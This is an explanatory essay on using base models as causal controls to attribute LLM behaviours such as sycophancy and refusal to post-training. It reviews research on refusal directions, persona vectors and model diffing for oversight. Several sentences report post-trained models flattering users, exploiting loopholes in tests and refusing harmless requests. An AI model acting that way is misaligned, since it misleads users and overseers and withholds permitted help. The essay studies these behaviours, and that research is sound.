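# Using the base model as a control for attributing behaviors to post-training

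## Base models, post-training and what comparing them can show

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) on trillions of tokens of text. The resulting checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's weights, is the base model. In post-training, they train the base model further to answer questions, follow instructions, decline some requests or reason step by step. The public mostly uses post-trained models, in chatbots and coding tools.

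Post-trained models flatter their users, refuse harmless requests and exploit loopholes in tests. To find out where such a trait came from, researchers often run the same test on the base model. If the base model rarely flatters and the post-trained model often does, they attribute the flattery to post-training. The base model serves as a control, much like the untreated group in a clinical trial. Anyone with both sets of weights can easily make this comparison, and it gives fairly good evidence that post-training changed how often the model flatters. But it is also easy to draw two broader conclusions from the same results, which support them less well.

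### The training stages

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example of the whole training sequence because its documentation is unusually complete. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages in training the base model. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A final stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, extends the length of text the model can handle. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and written-out reasoning, so the base model has already been trained on the kind of text that post-training uses.

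Post-training has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses to prompts. Preference optimization trains it to favor the better of two responses, and open projects usually use direct preference optimization (DPO) for this. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model based on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Ettinger and colleagues put the same base model through these stages twice, with different data, to produce Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Another branch, RL-Zero, skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, base training took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, and post-training took about 9 days, including repeated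 runs to choose settings.

Other developers use other sequences. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows six open base models through post-training, reports that Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, in that order. "Post-training" therefore refers to a different set of stages for each model. For the Olmo and Apertus models in that study, the developers released a checkpoint after every stage, so researchers can follow a change step by step. For Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the study compares only the base model and the final model.

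### What a base model does with a prompt

A base model continues text. Given only a question, it may write an answer, more exam-style questions, or a forum user's complaint about the question, because documents in its training data continue in all of these ways. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing text can take considerable ability. For example, a model must be able to do long multiplication to accurately continue a worked solution to 347 × 28.

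A researcher can make a base model act as a rudimentary assistant by writing the prompt as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model write the Assistant's next turn. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 version that put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. The Assistant was helpful in all of them, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation. Post-trained models have a fixed layout for dialogues, called the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends.

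The base model already flatters and refuses at some rate under any given prompt, because people flatter and refuse in the text it learned from. Marks and colleagues go further and argue that post-training mostly elicits and refines one of the many characters a base model can simulate, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

Comparisons that look inside the two models require four more terms. A layer is one of the successive processing steps the text passes through. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Diff Mining* (2026), for example, characterizes what a fine-tuned model has learned by comparing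 its logits with the base model's on the same text.

### The comparison as a causal claim

Statisticians have a standard way to define what "post-training caused this behavior" means. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on a unit as the difference between two potential outcomes: what the unit would do under the treatment and what the same unit would do under the control. Normally nobody can observe both, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a fourth grader who spends the year in a new arithmetic program cannot also spend it in the old one. Researchers usually get around this problem by averaging over many units or by assuming that two units are alike.

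A base model's weights can be copied exactly, so a developer can keep one copy, train the other, and observe both potential outcomes for the same model. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) applies this idea within pretraining. Its paired runs are bit-for-bit identical up to step 199 of 9,536. At step 200, one run in each pair receives a 194-token passage in one row of the batch. Since the rest of the training is deterministic, any later difference between the two runs is an effect of that passage.

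Write Y(P, F) for the rate of a behavior, on a fixed set of prompts with a fixed method of scoring, in a model with pretraining P and post-training F. The base comparison estimates

Y(P, F) − Y(P, none)

which is the effect of this post-training on this base model.

F is everything the developer did after the base checkpoint. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) notes that comparing public base and instruct models cannot identify which component of the recipe caused a change, so it runs controlled experiments that vary the training method while holding the base model and data fixed. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) makes a similar point about released models, in which data, training objective, size of update and training history all vary together. F also includes random variation. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds produce slightly different models, and a public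 release is normally one such run.

Holland also stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative. In the base comparison, the alternative is no post-training, which is a choice people rarely face. A developer who suspects that one preference dataset causes flattery needs a different contrast, Y(P, F) − Y(P, F′), where F′ is the same recipe without that dataset. For example, post-training as a whole might raise flattery by 55 percentage points over the base model, while removing that dataset might lower it by only two points.

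### Changed, created, determined

Suppose that a base model flatters in 5% of its replies and the post-trained model in 60%. A researcher could draw three conclusions, each stronger than the last: that post-training changed the rate of flattery, that it created the flattery rather than amplifying something already there, and that post-training, not pretraining, determines whether a model flatters. People often conflate these claims, but only the first follows directly from the difference in rates, and even that assumes that each model received a fair version of the prompts and was sampled enough times.

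The claim that post-training created a behavior is almost never literally true at the level of outputs. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model gives some probability to any flattering reply one could write. An observed rate of zero doesn't settle much either. If a tester draws 200 replies and finds no flattery, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% by the usual 95% bound, and another prompt might produce more. The claim has content only if it is about mechanism, meaning that the computation behind the behavior did not exist in the base model, and a difference between two rates contains no information about that.

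In one well-studied case, evidence from inside the models favors amplification of an existing mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, and finds a group that carries the user's stated opinion toward the model's answer. The ten strongest early heads of this kind in the post-trained model have an average effect of 0.116 on the paper's normalized measure, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The mechanism therefore existed before post-training, which more than doubled its strength, although the prompts could not be identical because the base model has no chat template. Anthropic reports a similar result for the Assistant Axis, a direction in activations associated with the Assistant character. The axis looks very similar in base models, where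 it is already associated with human types such as therapists, consultants and coaches. These findings show that a large increase in how often a behavior occurs is compatible with a mechanism that the base model already had, but they don't rule out post-training creating new mechanisms in other cases.

Comparing a post-trained model with its base model cannot show that post-training, rather than pretraining, determines a behavior. The comparison holds pretraining constant by design, so it would not reveal even a large effect of pretraining. Post-training is like the light switch in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005). People call the switch the cause of the light because it is the last factor to act and usually the only one anyone has to touch, but the light needs the wiring, power supply and bulb just as much. Testing whether different pretraining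 would have changed the result requires varying the pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) did this and found that cognitive biases followed the base model more closely than the instruction data.

### When the effect depends on the base model

For example, a developer might apply the same post-training to two base models, A and B, and measure how often each one flatters users.

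| Invented figures | No post-training | With post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 5% | 60% | +55 points |
| Base model B | 5% | 8% | +3 points |

A researcher who has only the A pair will report that post-training produces flattery, while one who has only the B pair will report that it has little effect on flattery. Both have correctly measured the effect on their own base model, but they are wrong to generalize it to post-training as a whole.

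The interaction is how much the effect of post-training depends on the pretraining it follows, which here is 55 − 3 = 52 points. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the same quantity for two drugs as p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, where the subscripts show whether a patient received each drug. If we treat using A instead of B as one drug and post-training as the other, the formula gives 60 − 5 − 8 + 5 = 52. Calculating it requires all four cells of the table, but an ordinary base comparison fills only two.

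Even a comparison with four cells may not show why an effect differs. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, distinguishes interaction in the strict sense, where the researcher intervenes on both factors, from effect modification, where the researcher intervenes on one factor and compares its effect across units that already differ in the other. Applying one recipe to a Llama base model and a Qwen base model is the second kind of study. It can show that the recipe's effect differs between the two models, but they differ in data, size, architecture and tokenizer. To attribute the difference to data, researchers would have to pretrain two models that differ only in their data.

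The size of an interaction, and sometimes its existence, also depends on the scale of measurement. In another invented pair, post-training moves one base model from 1% to 10% and another from 40% to 60%. The second effect is larger in percentage points (20 against 9), but the first is larger as a ratio (a tenfold rise against a 1.5-fold rise). Statisticians often prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the rate. The first effect is also larger on that scale, at 2.40 against 0.81.

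This can happen without extreme numbers. In Bulbulia's example, one group's outcome goes from 5 to 10 and the other's from 15 to 20. The effects are equal as differences but unequal as ratios (2 and 1.33), so the data show effect modification only on the ratio scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the general rule that if both factors influence the outcome, effect modification is always present on at least one scale. A claim that post-training has the same effect on both base models is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies the scale.

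The choice of units depends on the question. Percentage points measure how many replies are affected, so they suit questions about what users will see. Bulbulia recommends this additive scale for most policy purposes and advises choosing the scale before estimating anything. Log-odds are closer to what training does inside the model. When a model chooses between two one-token answers, the log-odds of one against the other equal the difference between their logits, so a shift of 2.40 is the same change in that difference whatever the starting rate. A and B both start at 5%, so any scale that rises with the rate will show a larger effect in A, and the choice of scale affects only how much larger.

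### Why no single share is "due to post-training"

When pretraining and post-training interact, one might still want to know how much of the flattery in model A is due to each. Epidemiologists have faced the same question about causes of disease. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 12 among people who both smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 1 among those who do neither. Without smoking, the rate in the first group would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking is responsible for 75% of its cases. Without drinking, the rate would fall from 12 to 4, so drinking is responsible for 67%. The total exceeds 100% because some cases needed both causes and are counted in both percentages.

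Model A behaves the same way. Without post-training, its rate of flattery would fall from 60% to 5%, a 92% reduction. With B's pretraining in place of A's, it would fall from 60% to 8%, an 87% reduction. Both figures are correct, but subtraction can't convert them into separate shares of the total.

Knowing that one cause came later does not help separate its effect from that of the earlier one. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine a person who smoked from 18 to 20, worked with asbestos from 45 to 65 and developed a cancer that required both. The effect of the asbestos depended on the earlier smoking, even though the two exposures never overlapped. The effect of post-training depends on pretraining in the same way.

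Changing one factor at a time makes the shares add up, but the shares then depend on the order of the changes. Base model B without post-training is at 5%, and base model A with post-training is at 60%, a rise of 55 points. If the switch from B to A comes first, it adds nothing, and post-training accounts for all 55 points. If post-training comes first, it adds 3 points, about 5% of the rise, and the switch accounts for the other 52. Averaging the two orders gives post-training 29 of the 55 points, but this average is a convention and would not help predict what happens to a third base model.

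Surveys of many models face a version of the same difficulty. Rothman and Greenland describe a kind of fowl whose shanks turn yellow if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees one strain turn yellow and calls the trait genetic. Another farmer, who owns only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds white corn, calls it dietary. *Diversity and its causes* recounts the geneticist Richard Lewontin's general argument that how a trait's variance splits between genes and environment depends on which genes and environments the sampled population contains. A researcher who surveyed fifty fine-tuned versions of one base model would likewise attribute all the systematic variation to fine-tuning, since nothing else varies. If the survey instead covered fifty base models fine-tuned with one recipe, the researcher would attribute the variation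 to the base models.

Nobody measures Y(none, F), the cell for post-training without pretraining. Filling it would mean running the post-training recipe on random weights, which would not usefully isolate post-training's own contribution. Training on the usual number of example responses would leave a network that could barely write a sentence, and reinforcement learning would stall because a random network almost never produces a correct answer to reward. The rates of flattery, refusal, honesty and correct arithmetic would all be near zero because the replies would be unintelligible. By that standard, pretraining is responsible for 100% of every behavior. Rothman and Greenland make a similar point about a 1960 claim that as much as 90% of cancer is environmental. If "environment" covers every cause outside the genes, the figure is 100% for any disease, before anyone collects data. The informative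 comparison is between two pretrainings that a developer could have chosen, for example with and without a certain kind of document.

### Model diffing

A difference in how often the two models show a behavior doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it, so researchers also compare the models' internals, which is called model diffing. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group, in 2018. The term comes from software, where a programmer reviews a change by reading the diff, a list of the lines added and removed, instead of rereading the whole program. Similarly, a safety auditor might examine how a new model differs from one already in use. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an early public description, presents model diffing as a way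 for an overseer to track, in high-level concepts, how a model changes during training. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model is one application of model diffing.

Researchers hoped that the differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version would be easier to understand than a whole model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a 2025 post by Dumas, Minder and Nanda, explains that fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so there should be less to reverse-engineer. The post adds that base models can probably also produce behaviors such as sycophancy, and that fine-tuning likely changes how often these behaviors appear and what triggers them. When Lindsey and colleagues proposed crosscoders, a method for finding which internal concepts two models share, there was already some evidence for optimism. Earlier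 studies had found that fine-tuned models use mechanisms similar to those of their base models, and that dictionaries of concepts trained on a base model largely carry over to its fine-tuned versions.

The weights only partly fit the hope that post-training's changes would form a short list. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base and instruct versions across several model families. Post-training altered 337 of 339 weight tensors (the arrays in which a model stores its weights) in Qwen2.5-7B and all 291 in Llama-3.1-8B. But the blocks of each model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and in six of the eight families the change was less than 5% of the size of the weights. The Llama-3.2 models changed more, by 11% to 16%, so the size of the change also depends on the training recipe. Because these small changes are spread over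 almost every tensor, they don't form a short list of edited weights. If a short list exists, it has to be a list of concepts or mechanisms, and researchers need a method to find it.

In the software analogy, a one-line edit can be easy to read but impossible to judge without the function it calls, which the diff does not show. Similarly, post-training edits a network in which nearly all of the machinery comes from pretraining, so the same edit may do very little in a different base model.

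## Choosing the checkpoint that serves as the control

A difference between two checkpoints is an effect of post-training only if nothing else separates them. The control should therefore be the exact weights from which the developer started post-training. Ideally, those weights were not trained on any post-training data, and their training data are open so that others can check. Very few released base models meet all these conditions, and many models with "base" in their names have already been trained on instructions.

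### Finding the parent

It is easy to pick the wrong parent checkpoint. The InternLM2 family of open models includes both internlm2-base-7b and internlm2-7b, neither of which is a chat model. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how post-training affects cooperation between language models, uses internlm2-base-7b as the control because the SFT model's documentation lists it as the starting point. internlm2-7b received additional pretraining, so comparing the SFT model with it would give the effect of SFT minus the effect of that pretraining, and the result could have the wrong sign.

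Sometimes the parent comes from another organization. Nvidia, for instance, built Nemotron-Cascade on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, and the chat model Zephyr is based on Mistral 7B. If the documentation is unclear, a researcher can compare the post-trained model's weights with those of each candidate. Post-training usually changes weights very little, so the real parent should normally be the closest match.

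### Post-training data inside base models

Ettinger and colleagues publish the full composition of Olmo 3's midtraining data, which shows how much post-training material a base model's training data can contain. Of 100 billion tokens, 1.1 billion come from example conversations collected for the SFT of Tülu 3, an earlier model from the same institute. Another 5 billion come from Flan, an older collection that rewrites benchmark tasks as instructions. About 8.3 billion are written-out reasoning, much of it generated by other developers' models. The long-context stage then draws two thirds of its tokens from the midtraining mix. According to *OLMoTrace* (2025), the entire post-training dataset of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, from the previous generation, had 1.6 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 base model was therefore trained on about nine times as much instruction and reasoning text as its predecessor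 was in post-training.

Developers include instruction and reasoning data in midtraining because it improves the base model. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining with and without this data, keeping the number of tokens constant, and the average benchmark score was 50.7 with it and 48.8 without it. However, they removed the chat template because, in their trials, models trained on its special tokens later produced those tokens in ordinary answers. This broke the automatic scoring and lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 49% to zero.

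The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) isolates the effect of instruction data more cleanly. It describes two runs that continued pretraining Index-1.9B, a small open model, from the same checkpoint for 50,000 steps each. The runs were identical except that instruction data made up 7% of the mix in one of them. That run scored 51.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 43.8 for the other. It also scored 28.9 against 12.8 on GSM8K, but did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference. Suppose a chat model built on the run with instruction data scores 55 on MMLU. If we used its parent as the control, we would attribute about 4 points to post-training and miss the roughly 7 points from the instruction data, because the parent's score already includes them.

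The comparison still validly measures what post-training did to this base model. But researchers often want to know what training on assistant-style text does, at whatever stage it happens. For that question, a base model already trained on some instruction data is like a control group that has taken some of the drug, so the comparison will usually understate the effect.

### Synthetic text, filtering and chatbot quotations

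Instruction datasets are the easiest kind of contamination to identify, since a developer has to add them deliberately. Post-training can also influence a base model through text that earlier models wrote. The Qwen team used several Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of pretraining tokens for Qwen3, including textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and instructions (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). *FineInstructions* (2026) goes further and converts a pretraining corpus into about 300 billion tokens of instructions and answers. A model trained only on those tokens is still a base model in the usual sense, because it has had no post-training, but all of its training data consists of instructions and answers.

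Gemma 3 learned from another model more directly, through distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities as well as the text itself. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports sampling 256 teacher logits per token. If a teacher has an assistant's habits, distillation can pass some of them on even when the text contains no conversations.

Filtering changes a base model by removing text from its pretraining data. The Gemma team filtered the pretraining data of *Gemma 2* (2024) to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances", and did the same for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Qwen's developers labeled more than 30 trillion tokens for qualities that included safety, and used the labels to select data. Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). If a filter removes many passages in which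 someone complies with a harmful request but leaves the refusals, the base model will learn that refusal is the more likely continuation, so the developer will have done some safety training before post-training begins.

A developer who neither adds nor filters anything will still pick up chatbot text from the web, where people have been posting ChatGPT's answers since its release in November 2022. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says the model's pretraining data run to January 2025 and lists web documents, code, images and audio, but doesn't mention instruction data. This omission is only weak evidence that the data contained none, since few developers publish a full list of sources as Olmo's do.

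A checkpoint's label doesn't reliably show whether it has had post-training, either. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base as a "pre-trained only" model but lists its training stage on the same page as "Pre-training & Post-training". Qwen also trained the chat template's special tokens so that people could fine-tune the model efficiently with the template. One user, who wanted a clean starting point for a new post-training method, publicly asked Qwen whether the model had received any instruction tuning, preference optimization, safety training or midtraining on conversations. Outsiders can partly check this by prompting the base model in the official template. If it replies and ends its turn correctly, it has probably trained on that template. Failing the test doesn't rule out instruction training, because a model can train on instructions without the template. Olmo 3's base model trained on billions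 of tokens of such data.

Arcee AI writes in *Trinity Large*, a post about its 400-billion-parameter model, that most "base" releases contain some instruction data. The company therefore also released TrueBase, a checkpoint taken 10 trillion tokens into a 17-trillion-token run. Its model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, lists the amount of instruction data as "None". The checkpoint was also taken before annealing, the gradual reduction of the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) near the end of pretraining.

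TrueBase still wasn't trained purely on human-written text. The data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity Large dataset, of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). TrueBase is also a poor match for Arcee's chat model, which had 7 trillion more tokens of pretraining. Arcee's ordinary base model is a closer match, but it was trained on some instruction data. It is the better control for studying what Arcee's post-training did, while TrueBase is better for studying what a model can do before training on instruction data.

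### The refusal study

Contamination became a practical problem in *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024), which tested the common assumption that models learn to refuse harmful requests only during post-training. The study used the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B (whose chat version is Vicuna). The researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted the replies that began with a common refusal phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

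The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were distinguishing between the two kinds of request and not just failing to answer. The exact rates deserve less weight, because a list of opening phrases will miss some refusals and, as the researchers warn, small changes to a prompt can change a base model's replies considerably.

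Kissane and colleagues then looked for a "refusal direction" in the models, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. In Gemma and Qwen, strengthening this direction made the base model refuse more, and suppressing it almost eliminated refusals. A direction taken from the chat model also worked in the base model. They concluded that chat training reinforced a mechanism these two base models already had.

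LLaMA 1's developers collected its web data before ChatGPT's release, so the model couldn't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna, its chat-trained version, gave long moral explanations. Strengthening the base model's refusal direction often produced what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims not to understand the request or not to be able to help. Suppressing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, suppression worked with the direction from Vicuna's own activations but not with the base model's. For this pair, chat training seems to have added a refusal mechanism or substantially changed the existing one.

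Commenters on the study objected that Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 weren't pure base models. They cited Gemma 2's safety filtering and the documentation for the next Qwen generation, Qwen2, whose pretraining included synthetic text and "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Qwen 1.5 may well have been trained on similar data. One commenter suggested testing Pythia, a set of models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. A participant in the discussion tested Pythia 12B, which refused 13% of harmful requests. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these were incompetent refusals.

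The objection is therefore not enough to support the original assumption. Pythia and LLaMA 1 refused without any known assistant training, and Kissane and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues with finding the same in Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022. One commenter had attributed the refusals to filtering but withdrew the comment because of the LLaMA 1 result. The commenter still suspected that filtering and ChatGPT text make newer base models refuse more eloquently. The word "assistant" in the prompt may also contribute, since, as another commenter suggested, a base model would probably portray a "henchman" with fewer scruples.

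The objection weakens the claim about mechanisms more. Gemma and Qwen may share a refusal direction with their chat versions because pretraining on human text produces one, or because their pretraining data already contained chatbot refusals. In the second case, "post-training reinforced an existing mechanism" would be true of these checkpoints but misleading about where the mechanism came from. The LLaMA 1 results aren't enough to show which explanation is right, because LLaMA 1 is also a less capable model, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this alone might explain the difference. Separating the explanations would require models that differ only in whether their pretraining data include chatbot text.

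### Controls other than the base model

When a developer releases more than two checkpoints, researchers can choose a control that fits a narrower question.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Final model minus base model | All of post-training |
| DPO checkpoint minus SFT checkpoint | Preference optimization, given that SFT came first |
| Base model minus a checkpoint from before midtraining | The later stages of base training, including any instruction data |
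| SFT checkpoint minus the base model after equal training on ordinary text | The content of the SFT data, apart from the effect of training longer |

Open model lineages make most of these comparisons possible. Tülu 3 8B has separate checkpoints for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but it was built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose pretraining data are not public. OLMo 2 adapts the Tülu 3 recipe, and its developers released the base model's training data, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes. OLMoTrace can match a response from an OLMo 2 model against the model's entire training data, including 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text. A researcher who suspects that the model learned a refusal from chatbot text quoted in that data can search for the phrase. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but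 doesn't prove that it did.

Stage-by-stage checkpoints can reveal changes that a comparison of the two endpoints would miss. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) follows four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and then through SFT, DPO and RLVR. For each trait, the researchers had a checkpoint continue text about a character with the trait and about one with the opposite trait, and took the difference in average activations as the persona vector. They added this vector to a model's activations, and a second model scored how much more strongly the trait appeared in the output.

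After SFT, only the impolite vector had weakened. The evil vector appeared stronger, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute to easier extraction from instruction-tuned models and not to a real change. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell mainly during DPO, and RLVR changed little further. The SFT checkpoint is the right control for attributing that drop to DPO, but the comparison measures the effect of DPO on a model that has already had this particular SFT.

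The pretraining checkpoints help rule out some sources of contamination. Usable persona vectors appeared after only 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, long before midtraining introduced instruction data, so that data can't have created them. Chatbot quotations in the early web text remain a possible source. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished Instruct model. Results were broadly similar in a second model family, Apertus, although most of the base model's evil vectors had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

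Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Steering shows that the post-trained model still responds to a direction from pretraining, but it doesn't show that the model uses this direction when it flatters someone without being steered, or that post-training added no other mechanism that produces the same behavior.

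A researcher who compares a checkpoint from before annealing with the finished base model may mistake the effect of a lower learning rate for the effect of new data. Ettinger and colleagues note that a model's quality in the middle of pretraining depends heavily on the current learning rate. For their 32-billion-parameter model, they averaged the weights of four checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, to measure its quality more fairly. In the Index experiment, scores rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall, both in the run with instruction data and in the run without it.

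Training a second copy on neutral text deals with this, much as a sham treatment does in medicine. Olmo's developers test candidate datasets this way. They train one copy of a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens each of candidate data and web text, and another on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, lowering the learning rate in both. When they tested quiz questions made from Reddit discussions, the copy trained on the questions scored 58.8 on MMLU, against 55.6 for the web-only copy, but slightly lower on GSM8K. Both copies had the same amount of extra training, so the content of the data probably explains the difference.

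The same design would work for post-training. A researcher could train the base model on ordinary text for as many steps as SFT takes, with the same learning rate, and use the result as the control. If refusals increase in both this control and the SFT model, the increase doesn't depend on the conversations in the SFT data. But ordinary text won't control for the chat format. To do that, the researcher would have to train the control on conversations that use the same template but leave out the behavior under study.

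Some recipes don't produce a single line of checkpoints. Beam's developers trained a separate safety model from the pretrained checkpoint, using SFT and reinforcement learning, and then used distillation to combine what it had learned with the abilities of a second teacher. The final model may not have been initialized from the safety model, even though its safety training came from there. Subtracting the safety model's refusal rate from the final model's would therefore compare a teacher with its student, not measure the effect of a training stage.

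### When the developer releases no base model

Sometimes the parent model exists but outsiders can't use it. The Qwen team reports results for Qwen3-32B-Base on 15 benchmarks, but Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen never released that model. Outsiders can look up its GSM8K score (93.4), but they can't measure how often it flatters or refuses, or examine its activations.

Researchers without access to the base checkpoint can still measure the released model's behavior under different prompts and compare successive versions. If the weights are public, they can fine-tune the model further to see how a particular dataset changes it. A smaller model from the same family may have a public base version, as Qwen3 8B does, and comparing that pair can suggest what happened in the larger model. None of these methods measures what post-training changed in the larger model itself. Training the released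 model on raw web text might make it write more like a base model, but wouldn't recover the original weights. To measure the change directly, the developer would have to run the comparison or give an outside auditor access to the base checkpoint.

Another company's base model might seem a reasonable stand-in, especially if it is about the same size. If Q is the substitute's pretraining, the comparison measures

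Y(P, F) − Y(Q, none) = [Y(P, F) − Y(P, none)] + [Y(P, none) − Y(Q, none)]

The first bracket is the effect of post-training. The second is the difference between the two base models, which nobody can calculate without the missing parent. The refusal study suggests how large this difference can be. If a chat model refuses 90% of harmful requests, the apparent effect of post-training would be 77 percentage points with Pythia as the control, but about 40 with LLaMA 1. Comparing internals is even harder, because two networks that started from different random weights have no shared coordinate system. Subtracting one's weights or activations from the other's therefore gives no meaningful measure of what post-training changed.

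## Giving both models the same question

A base model may not respond coherently to the prompt format that its post-trained version normally receives. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) asked both versions of Qwen3-1.7B open-ended questions such as "what fascinates you?" The base model produced gibberish in the chat template, so they gave it plain questions with a short instruction to answer and kept the template for the post-trained model. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the post-trained model's replies and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. They acknowledge that this comparison conflates post-training with the handling of the template, so the prompt may explain part of the difference.

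The chat template fails because some of its tokens never occur in ordinary text. Each token is represented by a learned vector, called an embedding, and pretraining can't give that vector a useful value if the token never appears. Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, found an extreme case in Nemotron-LD-8B-Base, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Its embeddings for the two markers that open and close a turn are exactly zero, because it inherited those slots from a parent model that used them for images and padding, and its developers trained the new markers only during post-training. Given the template, the base model writes out the role labels as text and repeats them. It can still answer mathematics questions, but its scores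 on code and instruction following drop sharply. The researchers attribute the low scores to a missing interface, not a lack of ability, and warn that using them as the baseline would make the gains from post-training look larger than they are. Their main results use plain prompts for the base model, and an appendix gives both sets of scores.

It takes a few minutes to inspect the markers' embeddings and read some sample replies before running a full comparison. The replies matter more, because an embedding can be nonzero and still useless. The check is worth repeating for each new model. For example, Qwen trained the template's tokens into Qwen3.5-9B-Base, so the failure of the older 1.7B model may not carry over.

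### What each format holds fixed

Giving both models the chat template keeps every token of the prompt the same. This works well if the control has already trained on the template, as an SFT checkpoint has. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) uses this method to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, and converts every prompt to tokens and back to check what each model received. With a true base model, however, the difference between the models also includes the effect of learning to read the template. Post-training does cause this effect, but a researcher studying flattery doesn't want to count it as flattery.

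Giving both models plain text also keeps the prompt the same, in a format the base model can handle. But the post-trained model is then working outside the format it was trained on, and may behave less like the assistant users meet. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. With their templates, the models mostly compared time to a river or a weaver, but without them they also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. A plain-text comparison could therefore underestimate how much post-training narrows the range of a model's answers in normal use.

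Both models can receive the question as a plain-text dialogue with ordinary "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. The base model often writes the user's next message too, so the researcher has to cut both outputs at the next "User:" label. The word "Assistant" may affect the replies, but it appears in both prompts.

The third option is to give each model its native format, which is plain text for the base model and the template for the post-trained one. Neither model is then at an obvious disadvantage, but the prompts differ, so any difference in behavior reflects post-training and the template together. This comparison is reasonable for asking how a finished chatbot differs from the raw model, but less suitable for asking what changed in the weights.

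*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) shows that native formats can reverse the direction of an effect. Maczan asked eight pairs of base and instruct models, with up to 9 billion parameters, about themselves. Another model judged whether each reply contained a disclaimer (such as "I'm just an AI") or a claim to have experiences (such as "I feel").

| Replies to questions about the model itself | Disclaimer | Claimed experience |
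|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruct model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Instruct model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

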